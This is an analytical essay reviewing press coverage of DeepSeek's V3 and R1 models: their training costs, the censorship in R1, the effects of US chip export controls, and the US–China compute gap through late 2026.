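He also singled out multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one. DeepSeek found that this improved V3's test scores, and it can also speed up the finished model's answers. The training savings came mainly from other techniques, including the mixture of experts, the handling of communication, and 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and are faster to process.

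### What the training cost

The number that alarmed investors was the cost of V3, not R1. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for a little under two months:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
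| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

DeepSeek did not publish the R1 figures until September 2025, so neither Chen nor Heaven could have used them. The V3 and R1 totals add up to $5.87 million. Even this sum is not a clear-cut total, because DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning and V3 to prepare examples for R1.

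Heaven warned at the time that the V3 figure was "not the whole story". DeepSeek had stated in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and the experiments on designs and data that came before the final run. The R1 total also excludes DeepSeek's trial runs on a smaller model, and neither total includes salaries. The $2 rental price is an assumption, and a company repeating the work would first need access to thousands of chips.

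Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full amount. Huxiu relayed a figure of several hundred million dollars from American podcasts, which is plausible for a company's whole research program but is only an estimate. The figure for the final training run is useful mainly for comparison with other companies' final runs. Even that comparison rests on thin evidence, since Scientific American reported only that rival models "are thought to have cost" tens of millions.

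Heaven's caution looks even better next to some later coverage. According to the subheading of that same story, DeepSeek had made R1 "for $300,000", although the text explained that this was on top of about $6 million for the base model. Anyone who read only the subheading would have underestimated the cost of even the final training runs by a factor of about 20.

A model's training cost is also a poor guide to the price of using it, where DeepSeek has kept its advantage. In August 2026, a research firm found that DeepSeek's V4-Flash model was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, AsiaOne reported.

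### Censorship

Chen's January article did not mention what R1 would refuse to discuss, which is odd because the magazine had closely covered China's rule that public chatbots uphold socialist core values. The article was about chips and efficiency, but it also presented R1 as a boon to researchers around the world, who would have wanted to know about those refusals.

People who run R1 on their own machines avoid the filters on DeepSeek's website, but some of the censorship remains because it is in the model's weights. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and put the same prompts to V3, which censored only about 13% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it includes only prompts that R1 censors, but it still suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's own post-training.

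*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 and found that when the model refused a question, its reasoning often ended as soon as it began. But skipping the reasoning was not enough to cause a refusal. When the researchers forced the model to skip it on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

That version is a model from the American company Meta, called Llama, that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. Meta didn't have to satisfy Chinese regulators when it built Llama, so the refusals probably came from those examples. If so, the round of fine-tuning missing from Heaven's account was also one of the ways censorship got into R1.

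R1 can also omit information without refusing to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted keywords in the model's reasoning and final answers on 99 frequently censored topics, including the Hong Kong protests and criticism of Xi Jinping, and found more in the reasoning in nearly every case. R1's reasoning is usually much longer than its answer, however, and would contain more keywords anyway, which weakens this evidence.

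Chen took up the subject in November 2025 in *Quantum physicists have shrunk and "de-censored" DeepSeek R1*, an article about Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that had made a smaller version of the model. Multiverse had announced in *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) that it had removed R1's censorship on politically sensitive topics, and it called the result "unbiased". Chen explained the Chinese rules behind the censorship, which her January article had not done. She also reported that Multiverse had tested its claim by putting about 25 sensitive questions to both versions and having an OpenAI model judge the answers.

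She also quoted a skeptic, Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University. He said that censorship affects every layer of a Chinese model's training, from data collection onward, and that so few questions could not show it was gone. The size of the *R1dacted* collection supports his second point, since 25 is about 0.25% of the number of prompts that its researchers found R1 would censor.

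## What the coverage said about chip controls and a US–China race

In her January 2025 article on DeepSeek, Chen wrote that early evidence showed US export controls were "not working as intended". They seemed to be pushing start-ups to use chips more efficiently, pool resources and collaborate, rather than weakening Chinese AI. By November she was calling chips China's biggest bottleneck, and most of the evidence since then supports that view. Her January claim was partly right, but mainly because the first version of the controls had a large loophole.

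### The case for Chen's claim

The US restrictions on chip sales, meant to keep China behind in advanced AI, look like a failure. Just over two years after they began, a Chinese company released a model roughly level with o1, which OpenAI had fully launched only the month before.

DeepSeek's engineering supports Chen's argument better than the timing does. Its H800 chips exchanged data slowly, and its engineers wrote their own code to hide the delay. A company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to write such code. Matt Sheehan, whom Yang had often quoted on regulation, told Chen that the controls had left Chinese companies little choice but to use limited compute more efficiently. Angela Zhang, the law professor behind Yang's account of the regulatory cycle, went further and argued, in a passage that CSIS quotes, that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation.

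### The loophole in the first controls

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, published a reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the week after R1 came out. He argued that the controls had not failed, because they were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands.

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, also supports the controls but was more critical of them. The October 2022 rules blocked a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the limits. But Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that it can blow to switch off defective parts. It blew fuses on the A100, then its best chip, to slow the data links without reducing processing power, and sold the result in China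 as the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

Former officials told Allen that the government had understood the problem by December 2022. Until it closed the loophole in October 2023, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as the American ones. Chen's phrase therefore describes the 2022 rules fairly, but it is a poor way to judge the tighter ones, which had been in force for only 15 months when R1 appeared.

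Chip controls also work slowly. A company can keep using the chips it already owns, so it loses little until competitors get better chips or build much larger clusters. Allen expected the main effect to come as American companies increased their compute tenfold and then a hundredfold.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

Chen reported two estimates of DeepSeek's stockpile. The Chinese outlet 36Kr put it at more than 10,000 chips, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, said at least 50,000. She gave both in a passage about A100s, so they looked like competing estimates of the same stock, but they mostly count different chips. The 10,000 are A100s that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, bought before the controls. The 50,000 are from the next generation, called Hopper. CSIS gives SemiAnalysis's breakdown:

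| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, as of January 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

Amodei had told interviewers that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but he corrected this in a footnote to his essay. Having that many H100s would have meant smuggling on a huge scale. By SemiAnalysis's figures, DeepSeek could have bought five-sixths of its 60,000 chips legally, and half of the 60,000 were H20s, which are better suited to running models than to training them.

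These numbers are uncertain because SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. DeepSeek would also have had good reason to hide any H100s. But its claim to have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s is believable, because much of V3's engineering addresses the H800's particular weakness.

### Did the shortage make DeepSeek efficient?

Amodei thought DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, so he expected an equally good model to cost a third or a quarter as much by then. V3 was somewhat worse, which he counted as another factor of two, so about an eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been normal.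 If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was about a fifth of that, a smaller drop than expected.

The argument depends on the fourfold guess by Amodei, who heads a competitor. An earlier estimate by his team was only 1.68-fold a year, though it left out hardware improvements. At that rate, V3 would have been well ahead of the trend. Allen cites a threefold estimate from the research group Epoch AI for better algorithms alone, which puts V3 close to the trend again. DeepSeek was probably very good at something every leading AI company was doing.

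Allen added that High-Flyer had been obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls existed, because trading firms compete on speed. His most important objection was that Chen's argument doesn't account for how much further Chinese companies might have gone with more chips. He also pointed out that Nvidia could not meet demand, so every chip it didn't sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one. That is a good argument for the controls, but it is irrelevant to whether they made DeepSeek more efficient.

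Comparing companies over time would give better evidence. If the controls spurred efficiency, Chinese companies should have improved faster than American ones after 2022, especially at working around slow links. If the controls held them back, the same companies should release better models when they gain chips and slow down when they lose them. Both could be true, because a shortage can change what engineers work on and still leave their company worse off.

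The early evidence fits that combination. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips was clearly a response to the H800, while its 8-bit arithmetic and mixture-of-experts design would save money on any chip. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. After R1 came out, DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a lack of chips was far more likely.

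One piece of evidence for Allen's view is weaker than it looks. Liang had said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much compute for the same results, and Allen attributed this to their use of H800s. But in the original interview, Liang attributed the gap to less efficient training methods and data, and Chen's article kept the reference to data.

### The guest essay against race framing

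On 21 January 2025, three days before Chen's article, the magazine published *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*. It was a guest opinion piece by Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who had run the electronics company HTC's business in China, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy. They objected to race framing, or describing AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win.

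Graylin and Triolo argued that the American strategy assumed a lasting lead in compute, but Chinese companies were getting nearly the same results with much less compute. Restrictions also encouraged China to become self-sufficient and made it harder for the two governments to cooperate on shared dangers, such as accidents and misuse by terrorists. Graylin and Triolo preferred an international research project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, to the "Manhattan Project" for AI that some in Washington wanted.

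Amodei made the strongest case on the other side. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If the United States and its allies were the only ones with the chips, they would have the technology first. Because such AI could help build still better AI, even a short lead might become permanent. If China had it too, its government could put more of its talent and money into military uses. A country might therefore risk more by refusing to race, since the loss could be permanent, than by racing unnecessarily, which would mainly waste time and goodwill.

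That asymmetry is a serious problem for Graylin and Triolo, but only if a short lead can become permanent. Allen thought it was unrealistic to expect the United States to lead by more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive controls. If he is right and the lead doesn't compound, the United States will soon face a rival with similar technology and will need the agreements that Graylin and Triolo recommended. Amodei also had a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make his argument wrong.

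The essay's weak point is that it tied the case for cooperating on safety to the claim that the controls were futile. The case for cooperation would hold even if the controls turned out to work. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, negotiated arms control while restricting trade in technology. Both the essay and Chen's article said the controls were backfiring, so readers could easily have taken them as one position, but only Graylin and Triolo were arguing for a change of policy.

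### Idle data centers

In March 2025, Chen reported on a different problem in *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused*. Chinese companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024. According to Chinese press reports she cited, up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

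Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet in Shanghai, also reported that many new centers were unused, and that the state planning agency aimed to have at least 60% of all Chinese data centers operating by year's end. China did have a glut of data centers, though the 80% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole.

China could have both idle data centers and too few chips because training a leading model takes thousands of good chips linked together in one place, and many of the new centers were small, badly designed or far from users. CSIS cites an analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk, which concluded that poor deployment was a bigger cause of China's shortage than the number of chips. Chips from Huawei, China's main chip designer, were the most likely to sit unused, because few AI models could run on them.

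Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, yet there were enough of them there for rental prices to fall by more than half. Smuggling must have been substantial, which fits Allen's reporting that The Information, a technology news site, had found eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. In early 2025 the controls were apparently making good chips hard to gather in one place, but not impossible to find.

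Beijing still wants data centers in remote western China, now partly to use surplus solar and wind power, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

### Chips become the bottleneck

In November 2025 the magazine and the Financial Times published *The State of AI: Is China about to win the race?*, an exchange between Chen and John Thornhill, the newspaper's innovation editor. Chen called chips China's biggest bottleneck. She also argued that getting AI into wide use might matter more than having the most advanced model.

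The emphasis had changed since January. Read alone, the January article gave the impression that the controls were helping China, while the November exchange gave the opposite impression. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because companies can respond to a shortage with clever engineering and still be short of chips.

Chip limits are only a partial obstacle to the adoption she describes. Running a model for millions of people also takes chips, but users of open-weight models can supply their own, so Chinese developers don't have to provide them all. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, notes that Chinese models led token use in 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. This gives her argument some support, but OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price, and many large businesses buy directly from American companies.

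Chen reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek V4. American companies charged far more for comparable models. When handling a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needed 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model did, and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text. DeepSeek had also adapted V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

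V4 is good evidence for both of Chen's positions. DeepSeek was still making large efficiency gains, as she had predicted in January 2025. But the company said that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many people it could serve with V4-Pro, and that it expected to cut the model's price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year.

### The gap in late 2026

Chinese models were catching up for much of 2026. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China's advances had put American AI policy at a crossroads. DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind, according to Parekh, citing The Information. Graylin and Triolo exaggerated when they wrote in January 2025 that the gap had all but disappeared, but a gap of a few months is still much smaller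 than most supporters of the controls had hoped for.

The gap in compute is far larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times the central estimate and about eight times the top of the range.

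The national figures are hardly better for China. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. They rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100. If a 910B, which has half the silicon, does half as much, the chips together equal about 920,000 H100s, less than Colossus 2 alone. China now has more than a million AI chips of its own, but Amodei's question about whether it could get millions was really about computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, and they think the controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

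Chinese companies made up much of the difference by renting chips abroad. Under the old rules, a company in Beijing could legally use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. According to a South China Morning Post report relayed by ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), China's remote access in 2026 was equivalent to a million H100s, or about 12 Horingers, and was expected to reach 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. This helps explain how Chinese models stayed so close with so few domestic chips, and makes their success in 2026 weak evidence that companies can do without American hardware.

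In November the United States moved to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, said its new rule would bring remote access into line with the restrictions on shipping chips. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must identify their users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Parekh reports that existing data centers have 90 days to get a license.

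Cornelißen (2026), in the German report *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, says anyone supplying American chips to an overseas data center needs a license if the data center offers companies from China and other embargoed countries more compute than about 750 H100s. That limit is low. With 750 chips, V3's training run would have taken about five months instead of just under two, and leading models now need far more compute than V3 did.

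The rule is close to the test that was missing in January 2025, because it suddenly takes chips away from companies that had them. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, got most of its Nvidia compute from abroad and relied on it to train Kimi K3. According to Cornelißen, Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027 if the company loses that access entirely. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had moved its target for releasing GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year, and the new restrictions could push it into 2027. All of these dates come from unnamed insiders. The rule can't have caused much of Zhipu's first delay, since existing data centers still had until February to get a license.

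Distillation makes the test harder to interpret. In 2025 Allen called the evidence that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs "quite strong", because its models sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT. That evidence was weaker than he thought, since the OpenAI output in V3's web data could also explain it. Parekh reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026, and that Chinese researchers say the two companies' models now put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The DeepSeek researchers who put the gap at three to six months thought it could reach nine if distillation became impossible. If Chinese companies fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether losing access to American models or to chips did more damage.

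Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortage. It has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, which has given Huawei a large market in which to improve. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported in December 2026 that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. In early 2025, DeepSeek had found Huawei's chips usable for running models but unattractive for training them. Serving customers on Ascends eases the shortage that limited V4-Pro and frees Nvidia chips for training, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek can train its next leading model without Nvidia chips.
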